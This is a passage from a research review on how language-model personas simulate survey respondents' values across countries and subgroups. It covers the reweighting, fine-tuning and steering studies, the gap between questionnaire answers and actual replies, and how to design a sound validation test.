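There is good evidence that the mix of people in each country explains little of why some countries, such as Sweden, match the models better than others. Sweden has more graduates and fewer religious people. To adjust for such differences, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that its mix of 15 characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, resembled that of the whole sample. A Swede whose characteristics are common across Europe but rare in Sweden counted for more. The differences between countries barely changed, though the reweighting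 didn't fully equalize religion. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

The team then predicted each person's alignment score from their country, from the 15 characteristics, and from both. Country alone explained between 7.3 per cent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation, about as much as the 15 characteristics together or more. Country and characteristics combined explained the most, from 27.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. More than half of the variation was still between people whom the survey's categories could not tell apart.

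These percentages describe how close people's answers are to a model's, not what people value. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, people who answer 2 and 8 get the same alignment score even though they disagree. The country people live in could therefore explain little of the variation in alignment even if people in neighbouring countries think very differently.

For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained a much smaller share of the variation on the 21 PVQ items than on the full set of questions, and its importance relative to the personal characteristics also fell. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as country still explained far more than the characteristics did. The general result fits the earlier finding that countries account for very little of the variation in some PVQ items. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the wider set of questions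 also reflect a country's political climate and media. Someone building a persona from Schwartz's values therefore has less reason to start with nationality than someone simulating opinions on the European Union.

Nationality is still a sensible first detail to include in a persona for many other questions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared groups of WVS respondents who differed in only one characteristic. Their answers differed more when that characteristic was country than when it was gender, age, education or income.

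### Country assumptions and individual attitudes

A persona's answers could come from the model's assumptions about its country or from the details of the individual. Wang separated the two by changing one part of the prompt at a time. His personas, based on the European Social Survey (ESS), had up to 20 characteristics, and he compared the same full profiles with the right country, no country and a wrong country. If the answers depended only on the other characteristics, changing or removing the country would not affect them.

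The table shows how well the simulated national averages correlated with the averages of the respondents' real countries. It covers the small model Qwen2.5-7B and the 29 questions whose scales run in the same direction as their wording, because the model often reversed the scale on the others.

| Country in the profile | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Right country | 0.56 |
| No country | 0.40 |
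| Wrong country | 0.34 |

A wrong country name did more harm than no name, so the model was using the name. The estimate of the extra harm is imprecise, and its 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero. But the personas did not become similar to the wrongly named country. The rest of the profile still contained clues to the real country, such as the categories used for education. A simple classifier could identify the country from those clues alone 29 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by guessing.

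Extra personal detail sometimes made the results worse. Across all 42 questions, the median correlation was 0.44 with the full profile, compared with 0.52 with the country's name alone. Adding education, occupation and income to a short profile also lowered the correlation, and including income made the answers to questions about income worse.

Wang then tested whether personas reflected differences between people in the same country, such as whether more trusting people had more trusting personas. They hardly did, with a median correlation between a persona's answers and the real person's of at most 0.028 for either model. A regression on age, gender, education, income and political position reached 0.210, though it had the advantage of being fitted to people's answers. In a repeated run, 95 per cent of the variation between Qwen's personas from the same country was random. Asking the model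 to predict the person's answers instead of playing the person made no detectable difference. Labelling the ends of the scale in words helped most, but raised the correlation only from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions tested.

A model can reproduce national averages accurately while its predictions about individuals are useless. Suppose trust in the police averages 7 in one country and 4 in another. A model that answers 7 for everyone in the first and 4 for everyone in the second gets both averages right but can't identify anyone who distrusts the police. A model's accuracy on a country's averages is also a weak guide to its accuracy on individuals there. Swiss personas reproduced the pattern of their country's averages better than Israeli personas did (a correlation of 0.91 against 0.75), but Israeli personas matched individuals better (0.077 against 0.014).

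Wang tested only two small models, and his experiment can't show whether the country assumption comes from survey results or from stereotypes. Suchecki and Florès found that larger models do use personal details.

### Adding demographic details to American personas

Taday Morocho and colleagues tested personas with personal details within one country, so differences between nationalities could not improve the results. The table shows how often the models' answers exactly matched those of American WVS respondents, with and without a demographic persona. Guessing would match 27 per cent of the time.

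| Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Higher education | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Lower education | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| White | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| Black | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |

Without a persona, both models matched better-educated people more often, as the commercial models did in Europe. Personas narrowed the gaps somewhat, but for Llama this was partly because its match with the better-matched groups got worse. None of the changes in the table was statistically significant, and the lower-education group had only 45 people.

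The largest changes tended to be in small groups. For example, Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39 to 31 per cent. Estimates for small groups are also the least certain, so researchers who want to use personas for them need a larger human sample to check the personas against. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and newer or larger models may use the details better.

### Training a model on subgroups

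Fine-tuning can improve a model's match with subgroups more than prompting does. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 214 WVS questions answered by 2,012 Singaporeans. The study grouped respondents by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion, which gave 98 groups of at least 30 people.

The groups disagreed most about religion and least about trust and social ties. When asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, people aged 25 to 34 most often answered 5 out of 10, while those aged 65 and over most often answered 10. Most women over 35 were very worried about a war involving Singapore, while most men of the same age were not.

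Each of the 20,877 examples paired a group with a question and the group's most common answer, given as a number. The team trained seven small models on 50 groups, such as Malays or Buddhist women, and tested them on 48 new combinations, such as Malays aged 25 to 34. Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4 per cent without this training.

The test asked the training questions about new groups. The people in these groups had contributed to the training data as members of other groups. For example, a Malay aged 30 counts both among Malays and among people aged 25 to 34. A model could therefore have improved considerably just by learning Singapore's usual answer to each question. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the groups had the same most common answer. Comparing the trained models with one that always gave the country's usual answer would show how much they had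 learned about subgroups.

The gain also carried over only weakly to answers in the models' own words. An automatic judge compared those answers with GPT-4.1's, and training raised the models' average win rate on values by 2.2 points.

### How the average can improve while the gap widens

Before training, the models matched Chinese, young, male and Christian personas best, and older, Malay and Indian personas worst. Tan and colleagues found that training narrowed the gaps between groups in accuracy but widened those in mean absolute error, which measures how far answers are from the correct ones on average.

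A gap can widen even when all groups improve, if some improve more than others. But the result also depends on how the researchers define a gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values, divided by the highest. The table applies this definition to the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, with results averaged over the seven models.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
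| Highest accuracy | 48.9% | 67.7% |
| Lowest accuracy | 38.1% | 55.2% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Difference as a share of the highest | 22% | 18% |
| Largest error | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Smallest error | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference as a share of the largest | 26% | 33% |

Measured by subtraction, the gap in accuracy widened and the gap in error narrowed, while the relative measure shows the opposite. Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest error before and after training, but it fell by 0.098, slightly more than for Chinese people aged 25 to 34, who ended with the smallest. Training therefore did not help the majority at the minority's expense, although the ratio of older Malays' error to the best-matched group's rose from 1.35 to about 1.5.

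Some of the remaining gap may come from sampling error in the survey. The Malay and Indian groups in this table had between 37 and 56 members, and the Chinese groups between 113 and 307. If 40 per cent of a group favours one answer and 30 per cent another, the less popular answer comes out ahead about one time in five in a sample of 40, but only about one time in fifty in a sample of 300. The models may have been marked wrong more often for the small groups because the most common answer in the sample was not the most common answer in the wider group.

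### The stereotyping objection

Giving a model a person's ethnicity and religion, then treating its answer as that person's, implies that group membership decides what people think. Tan and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, because it trains a model on each group's most common answer. If 40 per cent of a group says homosexuality is never justifiable and the rest are spread over the other nine answers, a perfectly trained persona answers "never" every time and misrepresents 60 per cent of the group.

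Models also exaggerate how much groups differ. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent. Suchecki and Florès's over-determined personas had the same fault, whereas the answers of Wang's small models hardly depended on the individual's details. Neither kind of persona disagrees with its own group as a real member might.

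One remedy is to add random differences. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used activation steering to add a vector for each trait, such as religion or social class, along with random noise. This brought the spread of 100 simulated people's WVS answers much closer to the human spread than persona prompts did. Removing the noise undid part of this improvement. Noise makes the members of a group less likely to all give the same answer, but it can't show which members disagree or why.

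### When an accurate average is enough

Defenders of simulated surveys reply that many uses need only an average, in which individual errors can cancel out. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) supports this for pre-testing questions. In predictions recorded before the real survey, the simulated respondents' ranking of 22 candidate questions by average answer matched the real ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. However, the simulated respondents agreed with each other far more than people did.

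The reply holds well for this kind of testing, because a researcher can use the ranking to find questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, and the real survey will reveal any mistakes. It is weaker for choosing questions that divide particular groups. The simulation got the direction of group differences right on three of the four dimensions tested, but it made some clear errors. It predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than white respondents, but the real difference was small and in the other direction. It also failed to predict that city residents would keep theirs open longer than people outside the city.

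Wang accepts simulated respondents for a first, exploratory ranking of countries by their national averages, on topics where earlier tests went well and no comparable country has survey data. Where neighbouring countries had data, their average estimated a country's result with a typical error of 5.6 per cent of the scale, compared with 18 per cent for Qwen's personas.

The reply fails for research questions about differences between people, such as whether religious people trust the government more. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) and *Mind the Gaps* (2026) warn that a good overall match doesn't guarantee that such relationships are right.

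A national average is also a poor check on how a model represents minorities. Malays made up about 12 per cent of the Singaporean sample. If personas missed the Malay average by one point on a ten-point scale, the national average would move by only about 0.12. An accurate national average would therefore give a government little assurance that the simulation was reliable for planning services for Malays.

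When an assistant advises only one person, its errors can't cancel out across many people. The assistant can ask what the person values instead of inferring it from nationality and religion.

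## Whether questionnaire answers predict what the persona does

Most tests of personas only have the model pick options on a questionnaire, so they don't measure whether an assistant that has asked users what they value acts on the answers when it writes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with the replies they favour to users' everyday questions. The two produced quite different value profiles. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers much as real groups differ, but the shifts in the replies did not follow the human pattern.

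### Two profiles of the same model

Song and colleagues tested eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. For the questionnaire profile, they gave each model the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, and averaged the results.

The reply profile came from the Value Portrait dataset, which contains 104 real queries from chatbot users, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. To link replies to values, the dataset's developers had 681 people complete the 21-item PVQ and rate how similar various replies were to their own thinking. The developers tagged a reply with power if people's power scores correlated at 0.30 or more with their ratings of that reply.

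For each query, Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model was to write each of the five replies word for word, without having it generate any text. They scored each reply by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. To score a value, they averaged the scores of the replies tagged with it within each query, then averaged over queries. Suppose two replies tagged with benevolence score −140 and −160 for one query, and the only one scores −130 for another. The averages are −150 and −130, so benevolence scores −140. If power scores −170, the model's reply profile ranks benevolence above power.

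The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by rank correlation and averaged over the eight models. The researchers ran the same comparison for the Big Five personality traits, using a 44-item and a 10-item questionnaire.

| | Schwartz's values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

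Agreement between the replies and the 40-item PVQ ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower in the replies than on the questionnaire, and power ranked higher.

Reply length may affect these figures. Each extra token lowers a reply's total probability, and different values occur in different queries, so a value can score low just because its queries have long replies. Benevolence had the highest reply score in seven of the eight models and hedonism the lowest in five, which could reflect the texts as much as the models. When Song and colleagues divided each total by the number of tokens, agreement with the two PVQ versions fell further, to −0.04 and −0.16. The mismatch therefore appears with or without this adjustment, though its size changes. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same query would remove the differences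 between queries.

The five fixed replies were also less natural for some models than for others. The researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every query, then ranked all 15 by the probability the model assigned them. The most probable fixed reply typically ranked first for the GPT-OSS models but 11th for both Gemma models, below all ten of the models' own replies.

Song and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to replies that suited their questionnaire profile, but the link was weak, with a partial correlation of 0.06. They used part of the human data to tag the replies and the rest to test the tags. The 0.06 isn't comparable with the models' 0.3 because it describes single ratings, which vary for many reasons.

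### Items that reveal what they measure

On the PVQ, a model tends to give similar ratings to all the items for one value, which researchers often take as a sign of a stable disposition. Song and colleagues measured this with eta-squared (η²), the share of the variance in item ratings explained by which value each item measures. If a model rates both of two power items 2 and both of two benevolence items 5, η² is 1. If it rates one item for each value 2 and the other 5, η² is 0. Assigning the 40 items to the ten values at random would give an η² of 9/39, or 0.23, on average.

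The models averaged 0.53 on the PVQ but only 0.04 on the replies, which is exactly what random tags would produce. When the researchers replaced the models' probabilities with people's similarity ratings, the tags explained more of the variance than chance would (0.084 against 0.023), so the dataset contains some structure that the models' probabilities lack.

One explanation is that PVQ items make their purpose obvious. The researchers showed the models each item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measures it. They scored the answers with

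F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct pairings to which the model said yes. A model that recognises all four items for a value but also says yes to four others has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The models averaged 0.69 on the 40-item PVQ, 0.72 on the 21-item version and 0.09 on the replies. Saying yes every time would have scored about as well on the replies.

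The models may have understood the replies and still scored low, because the tags record which people found a reply similar to their own thinking. A reply that appeals to people who value power may never mention power. People might do little better on the same task, but Song and colleagues had no human results to compare.

For a more direct test, the researchers rewrote the PVQ items to describe conduct instead of naming a goal. The item about liking risks and adventures, for example, became one about someone who signs up for a cliff jump while the others watch from the shore. If consistent ratings depend on recognising the value, the rewrite should make them less consistent. Consistency, measured by η², fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, which chance could plausibly explain (*p* = 0.078). Rewriting the personality items had a much clearer effect, with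 η² falling from 0.49 to 0.24 overall and declining in every model.

The rewriting may not have disguised the values enough, since the models' F1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Even so, the average correlation between the questionnaire and the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42, so items about conduct may better predict a model's replies.

Post-training seems to make models respond more strongly to obvious items. Across four pairs of models, before and after instruction tuning, average η² rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original PVQ items but stayed at about 0.45 on the rewritten ones. Ratings of benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who checks a tuned model only with a questionnaire could easily overestimate how much its advice has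 changed.

### What a demographic persona changes

Song and colleagues then gave seven of the models eight demographic personas, using prompts such as "You are 80 years old or older" and an instruction to think, behave and talk accordingly. They calculated how far each persona moved the ten centred value scores from the model's default, then compared these shifts with how the matching demographic group differs from all 37,398 respondents in their European Social Survey sample.

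The comparison uses cosine similarity,

cos = Σ*a*ᵥ*b*ᵥ / (√Σ*a*ᵥ² × √Σ*b*ᵥ²),

where *a*ᵥ is the persona's shift on value *v* and *b*ᵥ is the human group's difference. It is 1 if the two patterns point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a group differs from the whole sample by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 on three values, and its persona shifts by +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The cosine is 1, although the persona's shifts are three times too large.

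| Persona | PVQ, 40 items | PVQ, 21 items | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Mean** | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

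On the 40-item PVQ, the personas moved in the human direction in 62 of 80 combinations of persona and value. In their replies, they did so in only 40 of 80, the rate expected by chance. The questionnaire shifts were also too large, averaging 0.67 relative to the spread between values in each profile, compared with 0.20 for people. Suchecki and Florès's over-determined personas exaggerated in the same way.

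The mean of −0.03 hides a pattern in the replies. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so their differences from its average point in exactly opposite directions. If every persona prompt moved the replies in the same way, regardless of its content, the male and female personas would have cosines of equal size and opposite sign. Their actual cosines are −0.59 and 0.62, and the pairs for politics and education look similar. Adding any persona therefore probably changed the replies in one common direction, which may have outweighed the effects specific to each persona.

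Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would cancel out the change common to both. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that these personas don't reliably move a model's replies towards the values of the group they name, but weaker evidence that the groups' differences have no effect on the replies.

### Personas whose values are stated

Song and colleagues scored fixed replies instead of letting the models write, and they did not test value personas. Their results therefore do not show whether a persona told to prize security would give more cautious advice in its own words.

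There is some evidence that a persona's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour. Yehudai and colleagues' value-prompted personas reproduced many human links between values and behaviour, but the personas reported their behaviour on further questionnaires, whose purpose may be as easy to guess as the PVQ's. Abbo and Belpaeme's prompts and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters show that a developer can bring out a chosen value in a model's free text, but not that a persona's PVQ score predicts how strongly the value will appear there. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, training lowered conformity ratings without producing the expected change in moral verdicts.

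*Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether personas choose actions that fit the values they endorse. Each of the 12 personas was a list of answers on the ten variables that Greco and colleagues used, with no name or biography. Four were moderate, four were at the extremes of the cultural map, and four mixed beliefs from opposite ends of an axis, such as strong religious faith and acceptance of abortion.

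The personas faced 616 dilemmas, one for each combination of 56 specific values from Schwartz's work and 11 topics. In one, a bungee-jumping centre has opened next to the site of the family's annual retreat, and the persona must decide how to spend its free time. In one prompt, the persona rated how strongly it agreed with the value in that situation. In another, it chose from six actions, with a mild, a moderate and a strong option for serving the value and the same for going against it. Lakerveld placed both answers on a scale from −1 to +1 and measured the distance between them. A second measure, the alignment rate, is an F1 score that counts only whether the two answers are on the same side of the scale. The table averages the thesis's results for six models.

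| | Distance (lower is better) | Alignment rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Moderate personas | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Extreme personas | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mixed personas | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Lakerveld concludes that personas generally narrow the gap between values and actions, but the measured distances between the two exaggerate this effect for moderate personas. With six equally spaced answers, a persona that strongly agrees with a value (+1) and mildly acts on it (+0.2) has a distance of 0.8, although its answers are consistent. A persona that somewhat agrees with the value (+0.2) and mildly acts against it (−0.2) has a distance of only 0.4. Moderate personas have short distances because their answers are near the middle, and their alignment rate was slightly lower than the rate without a persona.

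The extreme personas did better on both measures, so their improvement is more convincing. Mixed personas improved little, and the distance for GPT-OSS 20B grew from 0.56 to 0.65. This matters for simulating a population because many real people hold mixed beliefs.

Lakerveld points out that the improvement may come from words in the persona's description, such as "obedience", that match words in the options. A language model also wrote the dilemmas, and some actions labelled as opposing a value may not oppose it. Even a perfectly consistent persona could be inaccurate, because the thesis includes no comparison with the choices of people who hold the same values. The personas also picked actions from a list, so the test shows more about how consistently they choose than about what they would write.

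### Free answers against fixed options

Most tests of cultural alignment use fixed options, which could make a persona look less like its country than it would in conversation. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested this with the ten questions behind the cultural map. Five models answered as a 52-year-old married man with higher education from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, in four formats:

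- the survey's own options
- the same options in reverse order
- a proposition, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", with an instruction to take a clear stance
- a proposition with an invitation to answer freely

GPT-4o converted the written answers into survey options. The researchers checked 200 of these conversions by hand and found about 96 per cent correct. Their score gives partial credit for near misses. On a ten-point scale, an answer three steps from the survey answer scores 1 − 3/9, or 67 per cent. The table shows the five models' average scores with English prompts.

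| | Survey options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Bangladesh | 73% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| United States | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer more freely. These averages clearly support that only for the United States, and for Germany the worst format was one of the open ones. With just ten questions, one answer at the wrong end of the scale lowers the score by ten percentage points. The open formats also replaced neutral questions with one-sided propositions, so the freedom to write wasn't the only difference. The Bengali results can't show whether the conclusion holds, because for every model three of the four published scores repeat its English scores for a different format, probably through a copying error.

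The study is stronger evidence that the format changes the result. Reversing the survey's options lowered the score of GPT-4o's Bangladeshi persona from 85 to 62 per cent and raised that of Mistral Large 2's from 57 to 76 per cent. These changes cancel out in the averages. A researcher who tested only one model in one format could have reached either conclusion about fixed options.

### Wording, option order and repeated runs

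In one of Kabir and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o's German persona rated the importance of God at 6 on a scale where 10 meant very important. When the scale was reversed so that 10 meant not at all important, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. If the model favours high numbers, averaging the two answers to 4.5 removes the bias. But an average can hide that the persona has no settled answer, so researchers should report both answers.

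Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, changed the wording and answer options of WVS questions in ten ways and collected more than 167,000 answers from nine models. They found biases resembling those of people, whose answers also depend on how an interviewer asks a question. A persona could therefore have a realistic kind of bias and still be a poor match for the people it represents, because they answered only one version of the questionnaire.

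Such changes can also alter a study's conclusions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that three assumptions behind survey-based evaluation did not hold: that cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than of the test's design, that a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture. The result for the second assumption fits Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that country prompts worked much better on some topics than on others.

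How the software picks tokens also matters. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four small models without personas. He had the software either always pick the most probable token or draw tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. To compare a model with a country, he rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's and the country's average answers to each question, and took the mean of the squares.

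By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. A Mistral model that explained each answer before giving it was 0.188 from Americans when it always used the most probable token, but 0.022 when it drew tokens at random. With the same prompt, the method of choosing tokens therefore determined whether the model was more than twice as far from Americans as Iranians are from Germans, or about as close as another Western country.

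Even the Mistral setting with the closer match did not reproduce how people's answers correlate across questions. Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent and compared the correlations between all pairs of questions with those among Americans. On his scale, human populations are between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while this setting was at 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

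Repeating a prompt shows how much an answer varies by chance, but not how much it depends on the wording. To account for wording, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *ValueCompass*, averaged the answers to eight versions of each question, which paraphrased or reordered the scenarios, statements and instructions. They also ran some of the prompts ten times each and found a variance of less than 5 per cent. This stability is expected at their low temperature of 0.2, and it doesn't show that another wording would have given the same result.

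### What a sound test should include

Ye and colleagues argue that giving a model a scale and reporting the score has little scientific value unless researchers check the measurement. A reliable test gives similar results across contexts and repetitions, and a valid one measures what it is meant to. For a persona, validity includes predicting what the model does when nobody is asking about values. Since models may have seen the PVQ in training, a test should also include some newly written items.

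A developer might claim that a set of Polish value personas gives the advice Poles would give. In a sound test of that claim, the developer would fix the prompts, temperature and scoring before anyone sees the results. The questionnaire would use several wordings and both option orders, and the developer would report the spread of the scores as well as their average. If changing the wording shifts the personas' scores by as much as Poles and Portuguese differ, the test can't show that the personas answer like Poles in particular.

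Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers to each question to reduce random error. More answers don't make up for few personas or queries, because the result may depend on which ones the study uses.

The personas would then write their own replies to realistic queries on topics not used to build them. Raters who don't know which persona wrote a reply would judge how strongly it expresses each value, including values the persona is supposed to care little about. If most of the rating is automated, people should check a sample of the ratings. The developer could then test whether personas with higher PVQ scores for a value also express it more in their replies.

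The test also needs Polish participants, who could complete the same questionnaire and answer the same queries. Their responses would show how closely values and advice are related among people, and therefore how closely they should be related in the personas. The developer needs Portuguese personas as a control, and also personas with only a name, because merely adding a persona can change a model's replies.

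A researcher who only wants to predict answers to another multiple-choice survey can leave out the written replies and test the personas on held-out survey questions. An assistant that advises people needs the full test, because its users will see its replies but never its questionnaire scores.
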